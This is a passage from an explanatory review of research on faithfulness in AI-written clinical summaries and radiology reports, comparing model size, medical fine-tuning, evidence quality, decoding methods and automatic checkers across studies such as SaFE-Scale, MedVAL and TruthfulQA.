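An inaccuracy misstates something in the note, while a hallucination adds something the note lacks. Inaccuracies fell the most, and they are the errors that better comprehension should prevent. GPT-4's text was also slightly easier to read, at a US school grade level of 10.0 against 10.7, so readability and faithfulness improved together here. Omissions hardly changed. GPT-4 did well to omit no more in a summary over a third shorter, but this result gives little support to the claim that weaker models leave more out.

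GPT-4 still made some errors that it should have been good at avoiding, such as reporting a negative examination as positive and giving an interim plan as the final one. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of its summaries, but the most common type came from how the study prepared its data. In 15 cases, GPT-4 filled in words that had been removed to protect patients' privacy. In another 11, it made up details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, although the prompt told it not to add information. It also invented instructions and warnings to return, which Williams and colleagues say were often appropriate for the patient. When they stopped counting errors involving redactions and this kind of advice, the share of error-free summaries rose to 47%.

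That adjustment is probably too generous. Ordinary charts have gaps too, and GPT-4 made the most dangerous error in the study when it filled one. It wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The reviewing physician scored this error 6 on a 0-to-7 scale of potential harm, while GPT-4's errors averaged 0.57. Advice that no clinician gave is also a hallucination, even if it is appropriate, and a reader may conclude that the patient received it.

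The study therefore supports choosing GPT-4 over GPT-3.5-turbo, but neither is a small model. Van Veen and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, far more than most hospitals could run themselves.

### Small models in a Swiss hospital

Lausanne University Hospital could not send patient data to outside companies, so it tested models that it could run itself. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) evaluated six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on the hospital's French-language records. The researchers gave the models instructions but no examples, and did not fine-tune them.

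Small models can connect two plainly stated facts that are far apart in a long document. In one test, researchers hid the sentences "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple" in separate parts of long discharge letters, then asked what color the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral Small, with 24 billion, both scored above 99%.

The models did much worse when the task needed clinical interpretation. In a search for side effects of immunotherapy in 400 discharge letters, the best model scored only 0.35 out of 1. Clinicians were generally dissatisfied with or neutral about the models' discharge notes for patients. Summaries of discharge letters for health professionals also scored poorly, and the best result was 0.169 out of 1. This is weak evidence, because clinicians did not read those summaries and the score is ROUGE with a penalty for length. If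 the researchers used the original letters as references, a summary of about 300 words was bound to score low because it could repeat only a small part of them.

In the study, Meditron3-Phi4, a medical model, hallucinated in 11 of 20 translations of discharge letters into English, or 55%. The other five models hallucinated in at most two of 20 each. One of the five was Phi4, the general model on which Meditron3-Phi4 is based. Both have 14 billion parameters. The researchers attribute the medical model's poor translations to its fine-tuning, which cut off its output at 1,000 tokens. A hospital should avoid that model for this job, but its failure is not evidence against small models in general.

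The researchers conclude that small models are currently inadequate for medical summarization and other complex tasks. They did not test a large model, so their results don't measure how much one would have helped. The best model at finding personal data was smaller than any of the six they prompted. It was a RoBERTa model, an older type that labels words instead of writing text, and it scored 0.94 after fine-tuning on the hospital's documents, while the best of the six scored 0.34. Five of the six scored exactly zero on names, which suggests they failed to follow the task's format, since even a small language model can usually recognize a name. Prompted small models may therefore look worse than small models trained for the job, which need a separate comparison.

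### General models against medical ones

Medical training did not help the Lausanne model, and Van Veen and colleagues had found something similar. They compared Alpaca, a general model with 7 billion parameters, with Med-Alpaca, a version fine-tuned on medical questions and answers. Med-Alpaca did worse on most of the summarization tests. These comparisons hold model size constant, so they are good evidence that training on medical text does not necessarily improve medical writing. They are not evidence against fine-tuning on the writing task itself, because Med-Alpaca was trained to answer questions but tested on summarizing.

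*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) makes the broader case for general models. Kim and colleagues tested seven general and four medical models on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning and retrieving biomedical information. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Their statistical test implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general model with a medical one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, and over 97% when told to reason step by step, while MedGemma, a medical model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

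Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about cause or time rather than gaps in knowledge. This is probably the study's best support for the comprehension argument, since a model also has to keep track of cause and time in a long chart. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the reasoning and broad knowledge a model develops in large-scale training rather than from narrow optimization.

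Their comparison can't separate these causes because the two groups of models differed in size and age as well as specialization. The medical models they describe include MedAlpaca and AlphaCare, which have 13 billion parameters and derive from early open models. Some of the tasks also have little to do with writing from a source. In one, the model has to give the title of a research article from only its database number. A larger model may have memorized more titles, but a hospital wants a scribe that writes the note from the transcript rather than from memory.

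More recently, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial products that answer clinicians' questions. The general models did better on 1,000 test items. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the version published in Nature Medicine used newer general models and reached the same result.

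The finding is disputed. In the peer reviews released with *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), the published version, one reviewer wrote that the first draft's design and inferences had fundamental flaws, but allowed that frontier models may score highly on standardized tests. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports a heated debate and considers the effect on patient outcomes the more critical question. The result is only indirect evidence about report writing, but it counts against assuming that a product is more accurate because a company markets it as medical.

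### Newer tests of comprehension

Stronger models mostly do better on recent tests of reading and reasoning. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can remember and understand long medical conversations, which is close to a scribe's job. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scored about 60%, Claude 4 Opus about 53% and the older GPT-4o about a third. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the gap between their scores is large enough to matter, as is GPT-5's failure rate of about 40%.

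*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) is more useful for comparing models of the same generation. It tests models on questions about patients' electronic records. Some questions have a yes or no answer, while for others the evidence is lacking or ambiguous. The table shows scores out of 1 for three pairs of models, with the stronger model in each pair first.

| Model | Yes | No | Evidence lacking | Evidence ambiguous | Average |
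|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The weaker models were nearly as good when the record settled the question, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was better than its larger counterpart when the answer was yes. In every pair, the two models differed most in one of the two columns for questions the record does not settle, where a report writer should abstain or express doubt. At least for these models and this task, the results count against the idea that a smaller model more easily identifies what it can't answer. They are also the best current evidence that a more capable model would fill fewer gaps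 in the record with guesses, although answering a question about a gap is easier than noticing one while writing.

A capable model can still leave out necessary steps. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 31 models question simulated patients, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass, a model had to get the diagnosis right, ask about every topic that clinicians had marked as essential and complete all the required actions. Claude Opus 5 did best. It diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but passed only 29.4%, mostly because it skipped required actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller but also older, diagnosed 72.1% correctly and passed 2.7%.

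The same test suggests that skill with complete written cases doesn't always carry over to conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's diagnostic accuracy was 34.5 percentage points lower when it had to question the patient than when it received the full intake information at once, while GPT-5.4's was 12.9 points higher. A hospital choosing a scribe therefore can't rely on a model's results with complete written cases, even if the model is large.

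None of these newer tests involves writing a clinical document. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers that task in a Dutch academic hospital whose records system includes a language-model tool. In April 2025, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. They found the AI summaries about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. They only partially trusted another 11.6% of the AI summaries and rejected 3.1%.

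In Van Veen's study, by contrast, GPT-4's summaries were more complete than the experts'. Input length plausibly explains the difference, since a discharge summary has to draw on a whole hospital stay and GPT-4 mostly summarized a paragraph or a single note there. If so, a model's completeness on short texts is a poor guide to how much it will leave out of a long one.

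## The case that evidence and checking matter more than model size

The third position treats faithfulness as a property of the whole system that produces a report, not just the model. Developers and hospitals also choose what input the model receives, which examples it learns from, how the software picks each word and how someone checks the draft. Supporters think improving these parts does more for faithfulness than changing the model, and that a hospital can often start with the model it already has.

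Suppose 10% of a model's drafts contain a serious error. A check that catches 80% of those drafts leaves 2% of all drafts with an undetected serious error. To get the same result without a check, the hospital would need a model that makes a fifth as many serious errors. This assumes that such a good check exists and that it doesn't tend to miss the kinds of errors the model makes.

### Thirty-four models under six conditions

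The most direct test is SaFE-Scale (Safety-Focused Evaluation of Scaling), in which Wind and colleagues gave 200 text-only radiology questions to 34 open models of 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Each question had four or five possible answers. Before any model ran, a radiologist labeled each answer by what could happen if someone acted on it. An answer was high-risk if it could plausibly lead to harm, delay or serious mismanagement. One question concerned a newborn with scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the right lung and its veins. Two of the three wrong answers were high-risk because they would have led to the wrong treatment, while the third would not have changed the treatment.

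Every model answered every question under six conditions. The table shows averages across the models.

| Condition | What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | A clinician's short explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
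| Standard retrieval | Passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | A summary of Radiopaedia material from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | As much retrieved text as the model could take in | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The clinician's explanations, with a median length of only 32 words, cut high-risk errors by more than three-quarters and improved all 34 models. Retrieval, which a hospital could actually set up, helped much less. Filling the input with retrieved text barely raised accuracy and made answers take 50% longer, so the quality of the evidence mattered far more than the quantity.

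Poor evidence can also mislead many models at once. In the agentic condition, every model received the same summary for a given question. On one question, 29% of the models made a high-risk error with no evidence, 12% with standard retrieval, and 91% with the agentic summary. *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in report writing. LLaVA-Med, a medical image model, was given the "comparison" section of the original radiology report, which refers to earlier scans the model could not see. Its RadGraph score fell from 7.6 to 5.9 out of 100.

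The last column of the table counts errors that asking again would probably not expose. Wind and colleagues put each question to most models 20 times, with some randomness in the answers, and calculated confidence as

$$P = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log(n+1)}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $a$, and $n$ is the number of possible answers. The extra 1 allows for unusable replies. $P$ is 1 when all the attempts agree and falls as their answers vary more. An answer is dangerously overconfident if it is wrong, carries a clinical risk and has a $P$ of at least 0.80. With four possible answers, the model has to give the same one at least 19 times out of 20 to reach 0.80, because 18 gives a $P$ just below that.

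Confidence here measures consistency, not how certain the model sounds. The results still show that repetition is a poor safety check. Even with clean evidence, confidence averaged 85% on high-risk errors, compared with 98.5% on correct answers. In a separate test of eight models without evidence, taking the most common of several answers lowered high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%.

### Model family is not model size

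Wind and colleagues also estimated that the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, the model's family (such as Qwen or Llama) for 8%, and the interaction between the two for 4%. These figures do not compare the effects of evidence and model size, because the Qwen family alone runs from 0.5 to 235 billion parameters, and any effect of size within a family falls into the remaining 43%. The condition's share also depends on which conditions the researchers chose, and two of the six nearly gave away the answer.

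Results for individual models show that both evidence and size mattered. The table gives rates of high-risk error.

| Model | Parameters | No evidence | Standard retrieval | Conflict evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 13.5% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 9.0% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 8.0% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 5.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

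With good evidence, even when slightly muddied, the smallest model made fewer high-risk errors than the largest model did with no evidence. This is the study's strongest support for the third position. But when all the models had the same evidence, the larger ones still did better. The differences in the last column amount to only a few questions, since 1% is two questions.

The researchers also had groups of three models vote on each answer. Without evidence, a group of mid-size models (24 to 32 billion parameters) made high-risk errors on 4.5% of questions, and a "frontier" group (70 to 675 billion) did so on 7.5%, a difference of six questions. With standard retrieval, the rates were 5.5% and 5.0%, so the mid-size group no longer had an advantage. The models' ages may explain part of the original difference, since the mid-size group included Gemma 4, from April 2026, while two of the three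 frontier models were from January 2025 or earlier. The study included no proprietary models, so it doesn't show how the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have compared.

Voting did not make the models a reliable check on one another. Without evidence, all three mid-size models chose the same wrong answer on 4.5% of questions, and all three large ones did so on 7.0%. On average, the groups did no better than their best single member. This is a problem for the calculation at the start of this section, because a checking model may accept the writing model's errors.

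The study's main limitation is that the clinician knew the right answer when writing the evidence. For one question about stents in leg arteries, the right answer was that patients should routinely take two anti-clotting drugs afterwards, and the clinician wrote that guidelines recommend exactly this. Wind and colleagues therefore treat the clean-evidence result as an upper limit that no hospital should expect to reach. The risk labels are also uncertain. The first radiologist rated 33% of the answers high-risk and a second rated 69% high-risk, and they agreed on only 60% of the answers.

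Choosing from a list is also very different from writing a report. An AI scribe always has a transcript, so the closed-book condition has no real equivalent in its work. The comparison between clean and slightly flawed input is more relevant, and there one distracting sentence raised high-risk errors from 2.6% to 3.5%. Clean evidence also narrowed the differences between models. The average rate of high-risk error then ranged from 1.5% to 3.7% across families, which is a small gap in absolute terms, but the worst family still made more than twice as many such errors as the best.

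### Cleaning the examples a model learns from

Developers can also change what a model learns to imitate. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* with Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Two medical students in their final years of training checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital against the part of each chart describing the hospital stay. They marked 286 statements that this part did not support.

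Most of these were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who could use the rest of the chart and their own knowledge of the patient. But such examples can teach a model to add unsupported statements, just as reports that mentioned prior exams did. The researchers removed or replaced the unsupported statements and compared the effects of the original and cleaned examples. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all 100 examples and put five in GPT-4's prompt. Each version then wrote 20 summaries.

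| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original examples | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 words |
| Llama 2, cleaned examples | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 words |
| GPT-4, original examples | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 words |
| GPT-4, cleaned examples | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 words |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 words |

Cleaning the examples cut Llama 2's hallucinations by 40% without making it leave more out. Readability may have suffered slightly, since medical jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary. GPT-4's improvement, from 14 hallucinations to 8 across 20 summaries, is less certain because the counts are small. GPT-4 also did about as well with no examples, so the original examples may have made it worse, and the cleaned ones may only have avoided that harm.

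Even with cleaned examples, Llama 2 hallucinated more than twice as often as GPT-4 did with the original ones, and it left out about four times as many key facts. Cleaning the data was clearly worthwhile in this study, but choosing the better model helped more. Llama 2 is too large to count as a small model here, so the result doesn't show how much cleaning would help a model that a hospital could easily run.

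Training required cleaning only 100 examples, but routine checking is laborious because each student needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary.

### Changing how the software picks words

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A lower "temperature" increases the chance of drawing likely tokens, and top-k sampling limits the draw to the $k$ most likely tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search are the cautious options because they involve no randomness.

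In the earlier example, a model has written "There is a small right pleural effusion". If it gives a 70% probability to a full stop and 30% to "with adjacent consolidation", plain sampling will add the consolidation to about three drafts in ten, and greedy decoding will never add it. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would add it every time. Cautious decoding therefore removes statements to which the model gives a low probability, and these are not always the ones that lack evidence.

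*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 decoding methods on five medical tasks, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. Beam search did best on average, and top-k was among the worst. Methods without randomness had a median advantage of only 0.003 on ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 1. The choice of method mattered more in some tasks. For example, MedAlpaca scored 0.42 with beam search and 0.31 with top-k when answering medical questions.

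Larger general models scored higher, but they were no less sensitive to decoding method. These results are weak evidence about hallucination, because the scores only measure similarity to a reference text. Cautious decoding is still a sensible default, since it has little downside and gives more repeatable drafts.

*CCD* goes further by bringing in outside evidence as the model writes. The name stands for Clinical Contrastive Decoding. A separate image classifier examines the chest X-ray and estimates the probability of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart. The method then uses these estimates in two stages:

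1. It adds the findings that the classifier considers more likely than not to the model's prompt. At each step, it computes the model's log-probabilities for the next token with and without this addition, and averages the two.
2. It raises or lowers the score of each finding's name according to the classifier's estimate.

If the classifier gives a finding the probability $s$, the second stage changes the score by about

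$$\beta \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The default value of $\beta$ is 0.5, and the method limits the logarithm of the classifier's odds to between $-\log 10$ and $\log 10$. If the classifier puts pneumothorax at 2%, the odds are 1 to 49, which the method caps at 1 to 10. With half weight, the odds that the model writes "pneumothorax" next fall by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. This is the largest reduction possible at the default setting, so a model that strongly favors the word will still favor it. The adjustment applies to the word whether the report asserts or denies the finding, so it may also make the model less likely to write "no pneumothorax".

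Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MAIRA-2, an open model for radiology reports, without retraining it. On one large set of chest X-rays, MAIRA-2's RadGraph score rose from 16.2 to 19.0 out of 100, while methods designed for general images made almost no difference or lowered it. Word-overlap scores also rose, so there was no sign of a trade-off with fluency. The RadGraph gain was much smaller on another set, from 14.3 to 14.9.

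The method's largest gain was in naming five common findings, where the score rose from 16.1 to 27.1. That gain is partly expected, because the classifier predicts the same findings that the score counts. With the method, LLaVA-Med did slightly worse on questions about the location or type of an abnormality, which the classifier's 14 labels don't cover well. The scores are also automatic, and Xu and colleagues found that RadGraph is a poor guide to significant errors. The results are a good reason to test the method with radiologists, but they don't establish that it makes reports safer.

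### Comparing a draft with its source

The controls described so far try to prevent errors, while a checker looks for them in the finished draft. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) present MedVAL, a method for training a language model to compare a text with its source and grade the risk on four levels. Drafts at levels 1 and 2 count as safe, those at level 3 need expert review, and those at level 4 need rewriting.

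The training requires no grades from doctors. GPT-4o writes one accurate text from a source and another with errors of a chosen severity $\delta$, from 0 for none to 1 for dangerous. It then acts as a validator and grades both texts against the source. The method calculates how well the grades match the intended severity:

$$M = 1 - \frac{v_1^2 + (v_2-\delta)^2 + (v_2-v_1-\delta)^2}{6}$$

Here $v_1$ is the grade for the accurate text and $v_2$ is the grade for the altered one. Only examples with $M$ of at least 0.9 go into the training set. If the intended severity is 0.67 and the validator grades the texts 0 and 0.33, $M$ is 0.96 and the example is kept. If the validator instead misses the errors and grades both texts 0, $M$ is 0.85 and the example is dropped. In the main experiment, 1,131 of 2,000 examples met the threshold. Training on these gave better results than training on all 2,000.

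Twelve physicians graded 840 machine-written texts, including radiology impressions, consultation notes and Spanish translations, to test the checkers. The average F1 score of five models for separating safe from unsafe texts rose from 66% to 83% after training. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of warnings that are correct. Most of the gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that caught only 9% of unsafe texts before training. The average for the other four models rose from about 79% to 83%.

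| Checker | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 85.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 83.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o before training | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o after training | 79.2% | 90.6% |

Training mainly reduced false alarms in these two models, but both missed slightly more unsafe texts afterwards. That could be a bad trade-off for a safety check. Still, a 4-billion-parameter model caught about as many unsafe texts as GPT-4o, although it raised more false alarms. A hospital could run a checker of that size on its own machines, whichever model writes the drafts.

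False alarms matter because most drafts are probably safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are unsafe. If its rates held, the trained Qwen model would catch 84 of them, miss 16, and also flag about 223 safe drafts. Clinicians would find a real problem in only about a quarter of the flagged drafts, and they may stop paying attention to the flags.

The test may also have been easier than ordinary use, because Aali and colleagues asked the writing model to introduce errors into about three-quarters of the texts, and errors made on request may be more obvious than natural ones. On a separate test of medical error detection, MedVAL training raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 58.0% to 63.3%. The method also needs a written source, so it can compare an impression with written findings but not a report with an X-ray.

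### Errors that automatic checkers miss

Less specialized checkers have done worse. Hegselmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark hallucinations in 100 machine-written patient summaries. With the best prompt, it found only about a fifth of the hallucinations that two medical students had marked, and most of what it flagged was not on the students' list. The students often disagreed with each other too, and only 59% of the hallucinations on the final list were ones both had marked independently.

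*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, by Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), gives more recent evidence against relying on automatic checks. The researchers made four altered versions of each of 256 radiology reports, with one error per version. They asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) whether each report contained an error. GPT-4.1 caught 66.5% of the 1,024 errors and Llama caught 54.0%. The table shows the results for MRI reports.

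| Error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion moved from the right frontal lobe to the left | 49.0% | 33.7% |
| Physical impossibility | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 33.7% | 25.0% |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | A stable cancer described as progressing | 71.2% | 54.8% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | An urgent scan after normal findings | 79.8% | 67.3% |

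Both models did worst on impossible findings, which any radiologist should spot at once. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues think the models recognize familiar patterns in text better than they reason about the body. This is plausible because a recommendation for an urgent scan after a normal result conflicts with the sentence before it, while spotting the error in "metal calcifications" requires knowing what a calcification is.

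The models had a harder task than MedVAL's checkers because they saw only the report. Without the image or the original text, a model can detect a lesion reported on the wrong side only if something else in the report contradicts it. The researchers also used a basic prompt with no examples, and neither model is among the strongest now available. But the test was too lenient in another respect, because it included no correct reports. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how many false alarms either model would raise.

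The results weaken the claim that the choice of model is secondary, because the better model was also the better checker for every kind of error. MedVAL suggests that a small checker can make up much of the difference if it has access to the source and is trained for the task. Even an imperfect check could be useful. At GPT-4.1's overall detection rate, a 10% rate of serious errors would fall to about 3.4% if natural errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones and clinicians correct every draft the checker rightly flags.

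## Whether faithfulness to a source rises or falls with model size

The arguments for small and large models imply opposite trends. Faithfulness should fall as models grow if small models stay closer to their sources, but it should rise if it depends on comprehension. Much of the evidence that people cite concerns factuality, which is whether a model answers general questions correctly from memory, and factuality may depend on size in a different way.

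### Why larger models once seemed less truthful

The view that larger models are less truthful comes largely from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The researchers tested several families of models, including versions of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, had the best result. It was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

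The largest model in a family was generally less truthful than the smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was, in effect, that you can't see anything in it, which is true but not very useful. The largest model's answer was the superstition that you will have seven years of bad luck.

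Lin and colleagues call this kind of answer an imitative falsehood. People often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck, and a larger model learns that pattern better, so it repeats the claim more reliably. To rule out that odd phrasing had confused the larger models, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models answered those questions more truthfully.

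Even in a multiple-choice version, where saying nothing was not an option, a GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than one with 125 million. This suggests that saying less does not fully explain why the small models looked more truthful, although larger models did give more informative answers. The choice of questions put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because the researchers had dropped questions that it consistently answered correctly. But they had not done this for GPT-Neo/J, which showed the same trend.

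The result applies to models trained mainly to imitate text. Lin and colleagues expected size alone to help little, and they suggested fine-tuning on truthful examples or on people's ratings of answers. Several models released soon afterwards, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on such ratings, scored higher on the test but still far below humans. Developers now routinely train chat models this way. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that some trends reverse as models grow further, so a decline among small models does not reliably show how larger ones will behave.

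The nearest equivalent in a medical report is a stock phrase, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that the model never received. A larger model could learn such phrases better too. But Lin and colleagues gave their models no source to work from, and a source provides evidence that can outweigh a model's tendency to repeat learned phrases.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones to catch

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, controlled exactly what their models saw by training them on a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link a subject to an object. They trained models of increasing size and counted errors only where the right answer appeared word for word in the training data. Larger models made fewer errors, but getting the error rate down to 5% or less took a model about ten times larger than is usually recommended for getting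 the most from a computing budget.

The researchers also tested programs that try to detect such errors. Larger detectors did better on a given model's output, but errors were harder to detect in the output of larger models. In the earlier invented example, a detector cut the error rate from 10% to 2%. If a larger model has an error rate of 5% but the detector catches only half of its errors, 2.5% remain. A larger model is therefore safer after checking only if its error rate falls by a greater factor than the share of missed errors rises.

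Hron and colleagues studied recall of facts, so their finding may not apply to clinical drafts. But it fits the small comparison described earlier, in which LLM judges caught most of an older model's unfaithful sentences and almost none of a newer model's.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues raised a related concern in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024). According to a summary by Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia for Science Media Centre Spain, larger and more extensively trained models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simple ones, and they tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. Schellaert argues in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that human supervision won't solve the problem, because people rely too much on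 models and fail to recognize their mistakes.

As the paper's title suggests, size and training to follow instructions changed together, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size. Training alone can change how often a model declines to answer. A test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize declining. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 16, although they answered almost the same share of questions correctly (55% and 56%). If the test deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, the newer model answered about 22% of questions wrongly and the older one about 40%, so the higher score apparently came from declining far more often rather than from greater knowledge.

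### Nine models writing from supplied facts

In September 2026, Kochelka and colleagues at Charles University in Prague published a more direct test of faithfulness. They gave nine open models short lists of facts, mostly about Czech and Slovak subjects, and asked for one or two sentences that conveyed all of them and added nothing. Each list had one to nine facts in a fixed form, such as "okres Beroun | namedAfter | tavení stříbra" (the Beroun district is named after silver smelting). The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a related language with about 25,000 speakers. Each model produced 11,388 texts, and an LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored them from 1 to 5. The faithfulness score covered omissions as well as unsupported claims.

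| Model | Parameters | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 billion | 4.90 | 4.15 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4.96 | 3.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 4.94 | 3.76 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion active, 109 billion in total | 4.77 | 4.09 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 4.84 | 4.13 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion "effective" | 4.46 | 3.49 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 billion "effective" | 4.12 | 2.84 |
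| Tiny Aya | 3.35 billion | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.49 | 3.00 |

Faithfulness rose with size within the Gemma family, from 4.12 to 4.46 to 4.94. Among the five models at the top of the table, size made little difference. Gemma 4 31B scored higher than a Qwen model with about four times as many parameters, and Qwen3.5 9B scored higher than Llama 4 Scout. The researchers classed Scout as medium-sized because it uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. They classed the two largest models by their total parameters, although these models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

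Much of the small models' deficit came from one language:

| Model group | English | Czech or Slovak, same as the facts | Czech or Slovak, the other language | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (top two in the table above) | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Medium (next four) | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Small (last three) | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |

Without Upper Sorbian, the average gap between the large and small groups shrinks from about 1.2 points to 0.4. The score of 1.43 is also a weak measure of faithfulness in the ordinary sense, because the judge had to give a 1 to any text in the wrong language or left as a raw list of facts, and the small models often couldn't write a sentence in Upper Sorbian.

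The English scores are more relevant to most hospitals, and they may understate the differences. A text with one minor fault scores 4. If every faulty text had exactly one minor fault, about 3% of the large models' English texts were faulty, 6% of the medium models' and 30% of the small models'. Some texts had worse faults, so the true shares are probably lower. The gap of 0.03 between the large and medium groups could mean that the medium models made twice as many errors.

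Between English and Upper Sorbian, the large models' fluency fell by 0.90 points, to 3.53, while their faithfulness fell by only 0.12. They could write clumsy sentences that still conveyed the right facts. This is evidence against fluency and faithfulness being a single ability, although the two may still improve together as models get larger. The fluency figures are approximate because the judge was stricter than the human annotators, by an amount that varied between languages, and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian.

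Larger models' scores also held up better as the number of facts increased. GPT OSS 120B scored about the same whether it had one fact to convey or between four and nine (4.95 and 4.96), while Qwen3 1.7B fell from 3.69 to 3.25. A discharge summary has to convey far more than nine facts, so the test may be too easy to show the full advantage of a large model. That advantage may also have a limit at this level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the researchers ran for comparison, scored 4.92, no better than the best of the other nine models.

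### How the choice of judge changed a finding

A model that has learned more facts might be more likely to use them in place of its source, which would be a serious argument against large models in medicine. To test this, Kochelka and colleagues made three versions of each of 912 sets of facts: one unchanged, one with real names swapped so that the claims were false, and one with invented names.

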